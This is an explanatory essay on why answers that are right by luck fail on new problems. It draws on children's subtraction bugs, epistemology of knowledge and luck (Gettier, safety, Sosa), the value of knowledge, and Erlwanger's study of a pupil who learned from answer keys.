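# Knowing a Rule and Having Learned a Pattern: Why Answers That Are Right by Luck Fail on New Problems

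## Two ways to reach a right answer

Two people can reach the same right answers in different ways. One works out each answer from the rule that makes it right. The other has learned, knowingly or not, which features of earlier problems went with which answers, and relies on those features. When the problems change, the first person may still answer correctly while the second starts to fail. The difference matters to philosophers, who ask what knowledge adds to true belief, and to anyone who teaches people or trains computer programs on examples. Primary-school subtraction illustrates it.

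### A pupil who never borrows

A pupil subtracts two-digit numbers one column at a time, always taking the smaller digit from the larger. For 58 − 32, the pupil takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5 and writes 26, which is right. The pupil can get full marks on a whole worksheet this way, as long as the upper digit in every column is at least as large as the lower one. For 52 − 38, the pupil again takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5 and writes 26, but the right answer is 14. This problem requires borrowing one of the five tens to make 12 units. Taking 8 from 12 leaves 4, and taking 3 from the remaining four tens leaves 1.

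The two subtractions use the same four digits, with the 8 and the 2 swapped. By place value, 58 − 32 is 20 + 6, while 52 − 38 is 20 − 6. The pupil works out 20 + 6 both times. If the upper units digit is *t* and the lower one is *b*, the units should contribute *t* − *b*, but the pupil uses the gap between the digits, |*t* − *b*|. These are equal when *t* is at least *b*. Otherwise the pupil's answer is too large by 2(*b* − *t*), which is 12 for 52 − 38.

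The pupil's score therefore depends on which problems are set. Suppose the upper tens digit is always the larger one and both units digits are random, giving 100 equally likely pairs of units digits. The pupil is right when the upper units digit is at least as large as the lower one. An upper 0 works with one lower digit, an upper 1 works with two, and so on up to an upper 9, which works with all ten. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pairs, so the pupil scores about 55 percent. With three-digit numbers and random digits in the last two columns, the score falls to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 percent.

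### The research behind the example

Real children use this procedure. In the 1970s, a group around John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began to treat wrong answers in arithmetic as the output of definite procedures. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), Brown, Burton and colleagues reported that, in their experience, pupils follow procedures very well, but often the wrong ones. Teachers commonly assumed that pupils follow procedures badly. When a column in an addition problem came to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. His teacher had thought for much of a school year that his errors were random.

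In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call a wrong procedure of this sort a bug, meaning a precisely defined variation on the correct procedure. If we know a pupil's bug, we can predict which sums the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. An unintended slip, such as 7 − 2 = 4, is not a bug.

The bug in the example is called smaller-from-larger. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, analysed subtraction tests from 1,147 pupils in grades 2 to 5 and found this bug more often than any other. It appeared alone in 103 pupils and with another bug in 12, or about one pupil in ten overall. The next most common bug, a failure to borrow properly from a zero, appeared in 64. Smaller-from-larger differs from the correct procedure by only one missing instruction. VanLehn describes how to handle a column in four instructions: stop if the column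 is empty, copy the upper digit if there is nothing under it, borrow if the upper digit is too small, and otherwise write the difference. Without the third instruction, the procedure produces exactly the same answers as the bug.

Other evidence for the bug is weaker. OER Africa (2009) gives the results of a Grade 3 multiple-choice question, 90 − 36. Only 34 percent of the children chose 54, and 23 percent chose 66, the answer smaller-from-larger gives. But the question had four options, so about a quarter of children guessing at random would also have chosen 66. Failure to borrow also does not explain most mistakes. *Error patterns in Portuguese students' addition and subtraction calculation tasks* (Watson, Lopes and colleagues, 2018) sorted the errors of 697 pupils. The most common subtraction error was plain miscalculation, with 180 cases, followed by failure to borrow, with 139.

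Real pupils are also less consistent than the imaginary one. VanLehn found that bugs come and go over short periods, sometimes in the middle of a test. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), which presents a software library of wrong procedures in school mathematics, describes such misconceptions as remarkably stable. Both may be right if the gap in a pupil's procedure lasts but the pupil's way of getting round it varies.

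Brown and VanLehn had proposed a mechanism of that kind. Suppose a pupil's subtraction procedure is missing the step for borrowing. In 52 − 38, the pupil gets stuck when trying to take 8 from 2. Children in this position usually improvise. One takes 2 from 8 instead, which is the smaller-from-larger error. Another writes a zero, leaves a blank, or gives up on the problem. A child missing a different step adds ten to the upper digit but doesn't take it from the next column.

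| What the pupil does when the upper digit is too small | 58 − 32 | 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows correctly | 26 | 14 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 26 | 26 |
| Writes zero in the column | 26 | 20 |
| Leaves the column blank | 26 | 2 and a blank |
| Gives up on the sum | 26 | no answer |
| Adds ten, takes nothing from the next column | 26 | 24 |

On a worksheet without borrowing, all six children get full marks, so it is impossible to tell from their answers which one can subtract.

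### Rules, patterns and cues

In the everyday sense, the pupil has a rule. "Take the smaller digit from the larger" is short and definite, and the pupil applies it without exception. But this sense is too loose to help much because, as Hahn and Chater (1998) point out in *Similarity and rules*, any regularity can be stated as a rule. Newton's laws describe the planets' orbits, for example, though planets contain no representation of those laws. Hahn and Chater count a system as following a rule only if a representation of the rule inside it helps to cause what it does, as a motorist's knowledge of the traffic regulations does. The pupil may well pass that test too. Psychologists dispute whether rules and patterns differ in kind, but the pupil's procedure has a simpler problem, which is that it does not use what makes the answer right.

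In the strict sense, a *rule* is a procedure that solves every problem of a given kind by computing the answer from the features that make it correct. Subtraction with borrowing is a rule because it keeps track of which number to subtract from which and what each digit is worth, and together these determine the answer.

A *pattern* is a learned association between features of past problems and their answers. Those features may be what makes the answers correct, or the pattern may rest on a *cue*, a feature that went with the right answer in the problems the learner saw but does not make it right. The pupil's cue is the larger digit in a column minus the smaller, whichever is on top. On every worksheet so far, that difference has been the correct digit to write.

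A problem's *surface features* are what it looks like or mentions, and its *deep structure* is the set of relations that determine its answer. The bare subtraction 52 − 38 and a story about a shopkeeper who had 52 eggs and sold 38 have different surface features but the same deep structure. The problems 52 − 38 and 58 − 32 look similar but differ in one part of their deep structure, the relation between the units digits. Because 2 is less than 8, 52 − 38 requires borrowing, while 58 − 32 does not.

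A wrong procedure can persist however much the surface of a problem changes. Chen and colleagues encode 101 wrong procedures and apply each to several types of problem, some in symbols and some in words. One, similar to smaller-from-larger, is to always divide the larger number by the smaller. A pupil who does this when sharing 4 cookies among 6 children gives each child 1.5 cookies. Asked to cut 4 metres of ribbon into 5 equal strips, the same pupil makes each strip 1.25 metres long. The stories differ, but both require dividing the smaller number by the larger, and the pupil ignores that order.

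*Transfer* means success on new problems that differ from the ones a learner learned on. The definition specifies success because mistakes carry over too. Brown and colleagues found that the boy who wrote down the carried digit in addition did the same in multiplication. Transfer depends on how the new problems differ. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger can move from bare sums to problems about eggs or money, and from two digits to three (978 − 645 comes out as 333, correctly), and a teacher might reasonably take this for understanding. The pupil's method works on these problems because no column has the larger digit underneath, and it would fail on a sum that had one.

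A *distribution shift* is a change in the mix of problems between learning and use. The pupil who scores 100 percent on sums that need no borrowing scores about 55 percent when the units digits are random, and zero when every sum needs a borrow. The pupil uses the same method on all three tests, but the proportion of sums in which the cue misleads changes.

### Being right, being reliable, and having a reason that carries over

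It takes more than one right answer to show that a pupil generally gets problems of that kind right, and further evidence still to show that the pupil can subtract. It is easy to draw either conclusion without that additional evidence.

Accuracy is a property of individual answers, so a guess can be right. A right answer can even be evidence that the learner's procedure is wrong. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do teachers' work, includes an invented learner who answers eight subtraction problems and gets two right. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column reproduces all eight answers, and the two correct ones are the two that need no borrowing. Carelessness does not explain why the errors fall on exactly the problems that require borrowing, nor does trouble with zeros explain the three wrong answers to problems with no zeros.

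Reliability belongs to a procedure together with a supply of problems. On worksheets without borrowing, smaller-from-larger is perfectly reliable. It cannot fail there, and the algebra above proves as much. It can even beat the real thing. Suppose a second child knows how to borrow but makes a slip in one sum out of twenty. On the easy worksheet that child averages 95 percent and the first pupil, if careful, gets 100. Anyone who ranks the two by their marks will put the child who cannot subtract on top. For someone who will only ever meet that worksheet, this is no mistake; the pattern is quicker and does the job. (Whether its right answers are then a matter of luck, and whether the pupil *knows* them, are questions for the theory of knowledge.)

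It is harder to tell from a set of marks whether the reason for a pupil's success will carry over to new problems, because that depends on why the procedure works. Borrowing works because 52 is the same number as 40 + 12. The same regrouping works for any digits, so a different mix of sums matters only if it gives the pupil more chances to slip. Smaller-from-larger gives right answers only when the worksheet leaves out columns that need borrowing, so the pupil's success depends on the worksheet and ends when those columns appear.

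### Doing it and saying it

A child who has learned a pattern may still know what procedure he or she is following. The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger could probably state that procedure in one sentence. The difference between having a rule and having a pattern is therefore not the same as the difference between knowing what one is doing and going by feel.

VanLehn describes mismatches in both directions between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. Some children, when interviewed, explain how and why borrowing works in much the same words as a teacher, then make borrowing errors as soon as they start on the sums. Adults showed the opposite mismatch in a game that Brown and Burton devised, in which players had to work out a faulty procedure, or "bug", from samples of its answers. Once players felt sure of the bug, they typed in a description of it and took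 a test in which they solved new problems as the bug would. They frequently passed, even when their descriptions bore little relation to what they had just done. One student teacher wrote only "Does not like zero in the bottom" to describe a pupil who thought that any number minus zero is zero.

Knowing the steps of a procedure is different from knowing what they are for. VanLehn compares a novice cook, who can follow a gravy recipe, with an expert who knows that the flour thickens it and can switch to cornstarch when the flour runs out. To test whether adults understand arithmetic in this way, VanLehn gave five competent adults nine tasks that required them to redesign the usual methods. An easy task was to add from left to right. A harder one was to invent another way of borrowing, in which 53 − 26 is solved by adding one to the 2 instead of taking one from the 5. Four of the adults completed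 some of the tasks but not all, and the fifth completed none. All five could subtract, so a person can evidently know the rule for ordinary sums while only partly understanding why its steps work, though five people are too few to show how common this is.

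## When a right answer is a matter of luck

A person glances at a clock that reads twelve and correctly concludes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Bertrand Russell described this case in 1948, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* recounts. The person has a good reason for the belief, since clocks usually show the right time, but still does not seem to know that it is noon. If the person had looked a minute earlier, they would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

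Such cases became central to epistemology, the philosophical theory of knowledge, after *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) used two of them against a common definition of knowledge. On that definition, a person knows a proposition when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier assumed that someone can be justified in believing something false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. He also assumed that someone who is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces a second thing from it, is justified in believing the second. It follows that a person can start from a well-supported falsehood and reason without mistake to a truth.

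In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He doesn't know where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

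In both cases, Smith has a justified true belief but not knowledge. The coins in Smith's own pocket make the first belief true, but Smith's reasons for it all concern the coins in Jones's pocket. Philosophers call this *epistemic luck*, meaning that the belief is true by accident, given how the person formed it.

### Safety

One way to exclude such luck is to require that the belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers call this condition *safety*, and its best-known defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. They usually state it in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. A world is nearby if it differs only a little from the actual one. *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* (Zhao, 2021) sets out a version in which a belief that *p* is safe if and only if *p* is true in every nearby world where the person believes *p* on the same basis.

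The belief that it is noon passes the test when the clock works, because in the nearby worlds where the person reads twelve off the clock, it is twelve. It fails when the clock has stopped, because in one nearby world the person looks at 11:59 and still believes that it is noon. Smith's beliefs fail too, because Smith might easily have had nine coins and Brown might easily have been in Boston.

Safety is a weaker demand than infallibility. Someone can know the time from a good clock even though an elaborate hoax would have fooled them, as long as nobody came close to carrying one out. Versions of the condition differ in how much error they allow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard allows a few false beliefs in the more distant of the nearby worlds, while Williamson and Sosa allow none. There is also no exact measure of closeness. Williamson accepts that the condition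 is partly circular, because our judgement of whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we think the person knows.

### Why safety fails for arithmetic

Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, describes a woman called Paige who uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13. The screen shows 156, and Paige believes it. She doesn't know that the calculator is broken and generates its answers at random. Nobody can learn a product from a random number generator, so Paige does not know that 12 × 13 = 156. Pritchard had earlier told the same story about a man called Mathema.

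Yet her belief is safe. Twelve times thirteen is 156 in every possible world, so there is no world in which Paige believes this and is wrong. Any belief in a necessary truth, one that could not have been false, passes the test just as trivially, however the person formed it. The equation 58 − 32 = 26 is also a necessary truth, so a child who can borrow, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and a child who rolls dice all hold a safe belief if they end up with 26.

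Pritchard initially dealt with this by limiting the theory to truths that could have been false. Hirvelä argues that there is no good reason for this limit, and looks for the problem in the idea of luck itself. Suppose a football team wins 2–0 but would most likely have won by more otherwise. The score is different in most nearby worlds, but the fans were not lucky to get 2–0, because something at least as good would have happened anyway. To judge whether an outcome was lucky, we need to know what would have happened instead. For a belief, that means looking at the other beliefs the person might have formed. Paige, for example, might easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 146.

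### Global safety

We can fix this by testing the method on more than one proposition. Let *R* be the set of propositions that count as relevant to *p*. A belief that *p*, formed by method *M*, is *globally safe* if and only if, for every *q* in *R* and every nearby world where the person believes *q* by *M*, *q* is true in that world. Plain safety is the special case in which *R* contains only *p*. Once *R* includes 12 × 13 = 146, Paige's belief is not globally safe. Versions of global safety differ on which propositions belong in *R*.

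Pritchard requires every belief that the person forms on the same basis in a nearby world to be true, whatever its subject matter. Whether a belief counts as safe then depends on how we describe its basis. In an example that Hirvelä adapts from Alvin Goldman, a feverish man called Tom takes a thermometer at random from a box, happens to get the only one that works, and correctly reads 38.2 °C. It seems right to call his belief unsafe, as we must if his basis is "a thermometer from this box", but the belief is safe if his basis is "this thermometer". A very broad description, such as "eyesight", would leave people knowing almost nothing by sight, because they could nearly always easily misjudge something in view.

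Williamson lets the basis vary a little and limits *R* to propositions close to *p*, but he says little about what closeness is. In one of his examples, hunters believe that a deer is behind a rock, and the close propositions seem to be those the sentence "the deer is behind the rock" expresses at different moments. Hirvelä points out that this doesn't help with arithmetic, since "12 × 13 = 156" expresses the same proposition at every moment. Closeness cannot mean "true in a nearby world" either, because a false equation is true in no world.

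Hirvelä's own proposal limits *R* by what the person is trying to find out. A person knows something only if the belief comes from an intellectual virtue, meaning a stable ability to reach the truth in some field under suitable conditions, and only if using that ability could not easily have led to a false belief in the same inquiry. In one of Hirvelä's cases, Sofia points to an apple in a bowl where all the other fruit is convincing plastic. If she wants to find out what is in the bowl, she does not know that the fruit she points to is an apple, because she could easily have pointed to a plastic orange. She does know that there is a bowl on the table, because the plastic fruit has no bearing on that question.

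The subtraction pupil fits these definitions less neatly than Paige does, because the pupil's method is not random. Barring slips, the pupil will answer 26 every time the sum is 58 − 32. If *R* contains only possible answers to that sum, the pupil's belief is as safe as that of a child who can borrow. It becomes unsafe only when *R* also includes answers to other sums. For 52 − 38, the pupil's procedure also gives 26, which is wrong, and a teacher could easily have set that sum instead.

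| Condition | Beliefs that must be true in nearby worlds | Paige's 12 × 13 = 156 | The pupil's 58 − 32 = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety | The same belief | Safe | Safe |
| Pritchard's version | Any belief on the same basis | Unsafe | Unsafe if a borrowing sum could easily have come up |
| Williamson's version | Any close belief on a close basis | Unsafe if other products count as close | Unsafe if other sums count as close and could easily have come up |
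| Hirvelä's version | Any belief in the same inquiry, from the same ability | Unsafe | Depends on whether the inquiry is one sum or subtraction in general |

If a method always gives the same answer to the same question, a right answer can be lucky only because of what the method does with related questions. The pupil was lucky with 58 − 32 because the procedure that gave 26 fails to transfer, and would have given wrong answers to other problems the pupil could just as easily have met.

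### Which questions count as related

John Greco challenges this idea with a case. Fred, who is completely colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes, correctly, that it is green. All the frogs where Fred lives are bound to be green because of their evolutionary history, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there. Fred's belief is therefore true in every nearby world, though it is not a necessary truth that the frog is green. Yet nobody would say that Fred knows the frog is green.

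Pritchard's version can support this verdict if we count judgements about things other than frogs, since Fred could easily have looked at something red and called it green. The verdict is harder to reach if *R* contains only answers to the question of what colour the frog is, because Fred calls every local frog green and is never wrong. Under Hirvelä's version, Fred would then lack knowledge only on the other ground, that a colour-blind man's judgements of colour do not come from an ability.

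Fred is like a pupil whose school never sets a sum that needs borrowing, because in both cases the surroundings guarantee right answers. Anyone who thinks that Fred does not know the frog's colour therefore has a reason to say that the pupil does not know that 58 − 32 = 26. But the pupil's answer depends on much of what makes it right. If the teacher changes 58 to 59, the answer correctly changes to 27, so it would be harsh to treat the pupil as no better than Fred, who says "green" whatever he sees.

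Zhao argues that no choice of *R* gives the right verdict everywhere, and uses two cases about testimony to show it. In one, Roger believes that MI6, the British intelligence service, does not keep a secret collection of living brains in vats. He heard this from Novak, a friend who works there and is reliable on every other subject. Novak actually thinks that MI6 does keep such brains, and lies to hide it, but the lie happens to be true. As in the stopped-clock case, good luck made up for bad, since Novak lied to Roger but was also mistaken. Yet Roger could not easily have picked up a falsehood about MI6 from Novak, only the falsehood that Novak believes what he says. To call Roger's belief unsafe, we have to include propositions about the speaker's opinions in *R*.

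The other case, adapted from Jennifer Lackey, concerns Stella, a creationist teacher. She teaches evolution from reliable sources because the evidence supports it, and her school requires her to say that she believes it. Her class learns from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and philosophers widely agree that the children know this. But the children too could easily have formed a false belief about what their teacher thinks. If *R* includes such beliefs, what the children learned about evolution does not count as knowledge, but if *R* excludes them, Roger's lucky belief counts as safe.

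Zhao anticipates an obvious difference between the cases. Roger believes Novak because he thinks Novak knows, whereas the children can trust the curriculum whatever Stella thinks. Zhao removes the difference by adding that the children's parents have told them to believe Stella because she knows everything she teaches. But this weakens the case, because the children's belief now rests on a false one, as Smith's did, and it is less clear that they know. A defender of global safety could probably accept the dilemma, but still lacks a general account of which propositions are related to which.

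In arithmetic the range of relevant problems is easier to choose, because the rule itself suggests one. Place value determines the answer for every pair of whole numbers, so every such pair seems relevant. We still have to decide where the range ends. A child who borrows flawlessly but makes mistakes with fractions surely knows that 52 − 38 = 14. When we define a rule as a procedure that works for every problem of a kind, we assume some answer about which problems belong to that kind.

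Bernecker (2018), in *Against global method safety*, objects that the repaired condition is too strict. Zhao quotes one of Bernecker's cases, in which Mia walks into a soccer bar and asks a customer how a World Cup match ended. The customer knows it was a tie and tells her so. The fans in the bar are reliable about who won, lost or tied, but often wrong about the score. The customer could easily have given a wrong score instead, such as 1–1, and Mia would have believed it. She still seems to know that the match was a tie. By the same reasoning, a child who can always tell which of two numbers is larger knows that 52 is more than 38, even if the child cannot work out the difference.

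One reply is that two propositions are close only if they answer the same question. "It was 1–1" answers a question about the score, and Mia asked only for the result, so she still counts as knowing it. The reply also still rules out knowledge from the broken calculator, since 156 and 157 are rival answers to one question. But the pupil would then count as knowing too. "What is 58 − 32?" and "What is 52 − 38?" are different questions, so the pupil's failure on the second would no longer count against the first. To handle the pupil's case, a version of global safety has to include some neighbouring questions but not all of them.

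Bernecker also cites the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an "if … then" statement. Success rates vary widely with the statement's subject. If people's failures on one subject counted against their successes on another, very few could gain knowledge through this kind of reasoning.

### Success that comes from competence

Sosa, who had helped to introduce safety, later explained knowledge differently. Sosa (2008) treats a belief as a performance that can succeed on three levels. It is accurate if it is true, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it is true because it is competent. Knowledge, at its basic level, is apt belief. A review of Sosa's later book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells the example of an archer who shoots skilfully. One gust blows the arrow off course, another blows it back, and it hits the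 target. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

The person who reads the stopped clock is like that archer. They use a real skill, reading clocks, and form a true belief, but the skill does not explain why the belief is true. The account also applies directly to necessary truths. We can ask whether Paige's belief is true because of any competence without looking for a world in which 12 × 13 has a different answer.

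*Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019), an article on learning from what others say, credits Sosa with showing that a belief can be apt without being safe. In one of Sosa's examples, a man sees a red surface in white light and believes that it is red. A joker controls the display and might just as easily have shown him a white surface in red light. The belief could easily have been false, so it is unsafe. But the man's eyes are good and the light is normal, so his eyesight explains his success. The belief is therefore apt, and Sosa counts it as knowledge.

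The competence account, however, has trouble with the pupil. The pupil is good at finding the difference between two digits and gets 58 − 32 right by using that skill. If that is the relevant competence, the answer is apt. To avoid this result, we have to say that the relevant competence is subtraction, and that the pupil lacks it. But in the earlier definition of Sosa's that Hirvelä quotes, a competence is a disposition to reach the truth within a certain field of propositions. To say that the pupil cannot subtract, we have to include problems like 52 − 38 in that field. The competence account therefore also needs the related questions that safety theorists put into *R*, as part of its description of the skill.

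### Where the luck lies

The pupil also differs from the person with the stopped clock because the pupil's method is itself at fault. Reading a clock is a good method, and it would have given the person knowledge if the clock had been working. The pupil's method would be no better even with perfect eyesight, an honest teacher and a flawless worksheet.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) makes this distinction for machine-learning models, programs that learn from examples. Suppose a model for detecting Covid in chest X-rays relies partly on the empty space above the patient's shoulders. Even if its output is right, it is right partly because of how the patient happened to be positioned. In the usual Gettier case the luck comes from the surroundings, but here it is part of the process that forms the belief. Vandenburgh compares relying on the empty space to blaming a bus company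 for a crash merely because it runs most of the city's buses.

A high success rate does not rule out this kind of luck. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that calls every patient healthy is right for 98 percent of them, even though its answers don't depend on anyone's health.

Someone who uses a good method can still be right by luck because of their surroundings. In a case that Goldman made famous, a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He believes it is a barn because it looks like one, and he is right. The textbook verdict is that he does not know it is a barn, since he could so easily have been looking at a fake, though many epistemologists disagree. If the verdict is right, the driver lacks knowledge because of where he is, whereas the pupil lacks it because of how the pupil reached the answer.

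The two sources of luck can interact. Vandenburgh imagines a model that diagnoses Covid correctly but also gives that diagnosis to patients with SARS, a related disease. Where SARS is very rare, the model's Covid diagnoses are safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis. The method has the same flaw in both settings, but whether that flaw makes a correct diagnosis unsafe depends on how common SARS is.

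A model can use an irrelevant feature without its answer being right by luck. Vandenburgh gives a small example in which a model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and has to report *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The right answer doesn't depend on *y*, but the calculation uses it: *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, depending on *y*. The model is right in all four cases, so its answers are safe even though part of its calculation is irrelevant. The pupil's cue is harmful because it can make the answer wrong, as it does for 52 − 38.

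### Why knowledge is worth having

If a lucky answer and a known answer are both right, it is not obvious why anyone should prefer the known one. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Meno* (translated by Lamb, 1924) with two guides to Larissa, a city in northern Greece. One knows the road. The other has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Both will get their companions there. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always succeed, while the man with correct opinion will succeed only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man whose opinion is always correct will also always succeed.

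Plato's answer is that knowledge is more stable than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which were said to run away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions are as useful as knowledge while they last, but people easily lose them until they work out why they are true. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a road to Larissa that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller with only a true opinion about the route may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the road will carry on.

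Stability cannot fully explain why knowledge is better than a lucky true belief, since stubborn people also hold on to their opinions, including false ones. And some knowledge comes too late to be useful. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, imagines a dying man who wonders whether his son ever loved him. It seems better for him to learn the truth from a reliable witness than to believe a kind friend's correct guess, though neither will have any further consequences.

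Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good cup of coffee, which tastes no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee. If truth is what we want from a belief, a reliable source seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. As Dutant reports it, Goldman and Olsson (2009) reply in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* that someone who knows one thing is more likely to have further true beliefs than someone who is merely right about it, because a person who formed one belief reliably can usually form others in the same way.

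Dutant answers that this mistakes a symptom for a means. If a drug usually causes vomiting, vomiting is evidence that a patient took the drug, but it is not a way of taking it. Similarly, a reliably formed belief is evidence of an ability, and the ability leads to more true beliefs. This is a fair criticism of the claim that each piece of knowledge is more valuable than a lucky guess. It does not reduce the value of the ability, which is what matters to a teacher. A correct 26 on the worksheet is useful mainly as a sign that the child can subtract, and the pupil who never borrows gets 26 without being able to subtract.

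Dutant's own view is that, in a single case, knowledge is no better than true belief, but the value we should expect from each differs. Suppose someone offers you either a bundle of 100 lottery tickets or a bundle of 10, and tells you that one of the 110 tickets will win. Taking the larger bundle is sensible because it gives you about a 91 percent chance of winning. It is still the sensible choice even if the winning ticket turns out to be in the smaller bundle, making the larger one worthless.

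The same distinction applies to beliefs. Suppose being right about *p* has a value of 1. If someone knows *p*, the probability that they are right, given what they know, is 1, so the expected value of their belief is also 1. If someone only believes *p*, the probability given what they know is generally lower, even when the belief is true. Dutant's argument assumes that what we may rationally expect depends on what we know. A philosopher who thinks it depends only on what we believe will consider the two people equally rational and see no advantage in knowing.

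The lottery's lesson holds in arithmetic without that assumption. Suppose one pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and another knows how to borrow. If the teacher sets 58 − 32, both answer correctly and earn the same single mark. But before the teacher chooses the units digits, if every pair is equally likely, the first pupil can expect 0.55 of a mark and the second, barring slips, a full mark.

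## How learning from marked answers produces a pattern

Each mark on a worksheet depends only on whether the answer matches the key, so two procedures that give the same answers earn the same marks. Suppose one child knows how to borrow in subtraction and another always takes the smaller digit from the larger. If no problem on the worksheet requires borrowing, both procedures give the right answers, and neither child could tell from the marks which procedure is correct.

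When the marks don't favor one procedure over another, a learner may settle on the one that came to mind first or the one that takes less effort. Procedures based on cues tend to come to mind sooner and take less effort. In subtraction, finding the difference between two digits takes one step, while borrowing takes several.

A few problems on which the cue fails are often not enough to get people to learn the rule instead of the cue, because people make mistakes with a rule while they are still mastering it.

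### Ninety-five against ninety

Suppose a cue agrees with the right answer on 95 of 100 practice problems. A learner also knows the rule, but is new to it and applies it correctly only 90 percent of the time. If mistakes in applying the rule are equally likely on every problem, the average results are as follows.

| | Cue gives the right answer | Cue gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learner carries out the rule correctly | 85.5 problems | 4.5 problems |
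| Learner slips | 9.5 problems | 0.5 problems |

Following the cue earns 95 marks and following the rule earns 90. The two procedures get different marks on only 14 problems, and the cue is marked right on 9.5 of those. A learner who tries both and keeps whichever scores better will therefore usually keep the cue. The five-mark gap is the same wherever the slips fall. If slips are more common on the problems where the cue fails, as they might well be if those are the hard ones, there are even fewer problems on which the rule is marked right and the cue wrong.

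More practice of the same kind makes matters worse, because over 1,000 problems the cue leads by 50 marks on average, and chance very rarely reverses a lead that large. The rule would earn more marks only if the learner's accuracy with it rose above 95 percent, or if the cue started to fail on more than one problem in ten. But people get better at a rule by using it, and a learner who has switched to the cue has stopped practising the rule.

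When only the answer is marked, a slip in a sound method and a mistake from an unsound one are both marked wrong. A teacher who reads the working can tell them apart, which is why some forms of teaching and training include marking the steps as well as the answer.

### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old boy who had learned from marked answers for years. Erlwanger was visiting Benny's sixth-grade class to help pupils who had fallen behind, but Benny had completed more units than most of his classmates, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

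The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone at their own pace. An aide checked their answers against a key and returned the work directly to them. Pupils needed 80 to 85 percent on each test to move on. Benny had learned mathematics this way since second grade.

When Erlwanger talked to Benny, he found that Benny thought 2/10 was 1.2 as a decimal. Benny added the top and bottom of a fraction and then decided where to put the point. This gave him 1.5 for 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4, and it did not trouble him that all three were equal. To add 6/10 and 20/100, he added the tops and the bottoms and got 26/110.

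Benny's method for multiplying decimals was correct. He multiplied the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem, and put that many places in the answer. He got 8 × .4 = 3.2 and .2 × .3 × .4 = .024. The count works because each decimal place stands for a division by ten, and multiplying the numbers combines the divisions: 3/10 × 4/10 is 12/100. Addition doesn't combine them, since three tenths and four tenths make seven tenths. But Benny counted places the same way when he added, and wrote .3 + .4 = .07. By the same method he got 2.0 for 4 + 1.6, and 7.41 for 7.48 − 7.

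Counting decimal places is a rule for multiplication, but Benny also used it on problems where it does not work. He would get full marks on a test of multiplying decimals whether or not he knew what the places were for.

The exercises made it easy to work this way. Many sets began with a model answer and left blanks for the others. Benny traced over the model, then quickly filled in the rest, and his questions suggested he was looking for a pattern. If he scored below 80 percent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit the key. Because the pass mark was 80 percent, a pupil who lacked an idea needed for a fifth of the problems could still pass by getting the rest right.

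Years of crosses had not corrected Benny. The key listed one answer to each problem, so the aide marked 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. Benny knew that these were equal, but he concluded much more broadly that his wrong answers were correct ones in the wrong form, as Leatham and Winiecke (2014) describe in *The case of the Case of Benny*. He believed, for example, that 2 + .3 was .5 in decimals, 2.3 in pictures and 2 3/10 in fractions, and that all of these were the same answer. He therefore no longer saw a cross as evidence against his method, and he told Erlwanger that finding the key's answers was "like a wild goose chase".

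Erlwanger then taught Benny for eight weeks, in two 45-minute visits a week, emphasizing understanding. Benny was eager and seemed to improve. Five weeks later he could write 8/100 as .08, but he again gave .07 for .3 + .4. He also gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and explained that this was different because there were no decimals in the problem.

Measuring things unsettled Benny more than the answer key did. He was 157.5 cm tall and a friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his method gave 30.30. He could learn from the key only that an answer didn't match. The measurements gave him a reason to think that his method was wrong, and he began looking for an explanation.

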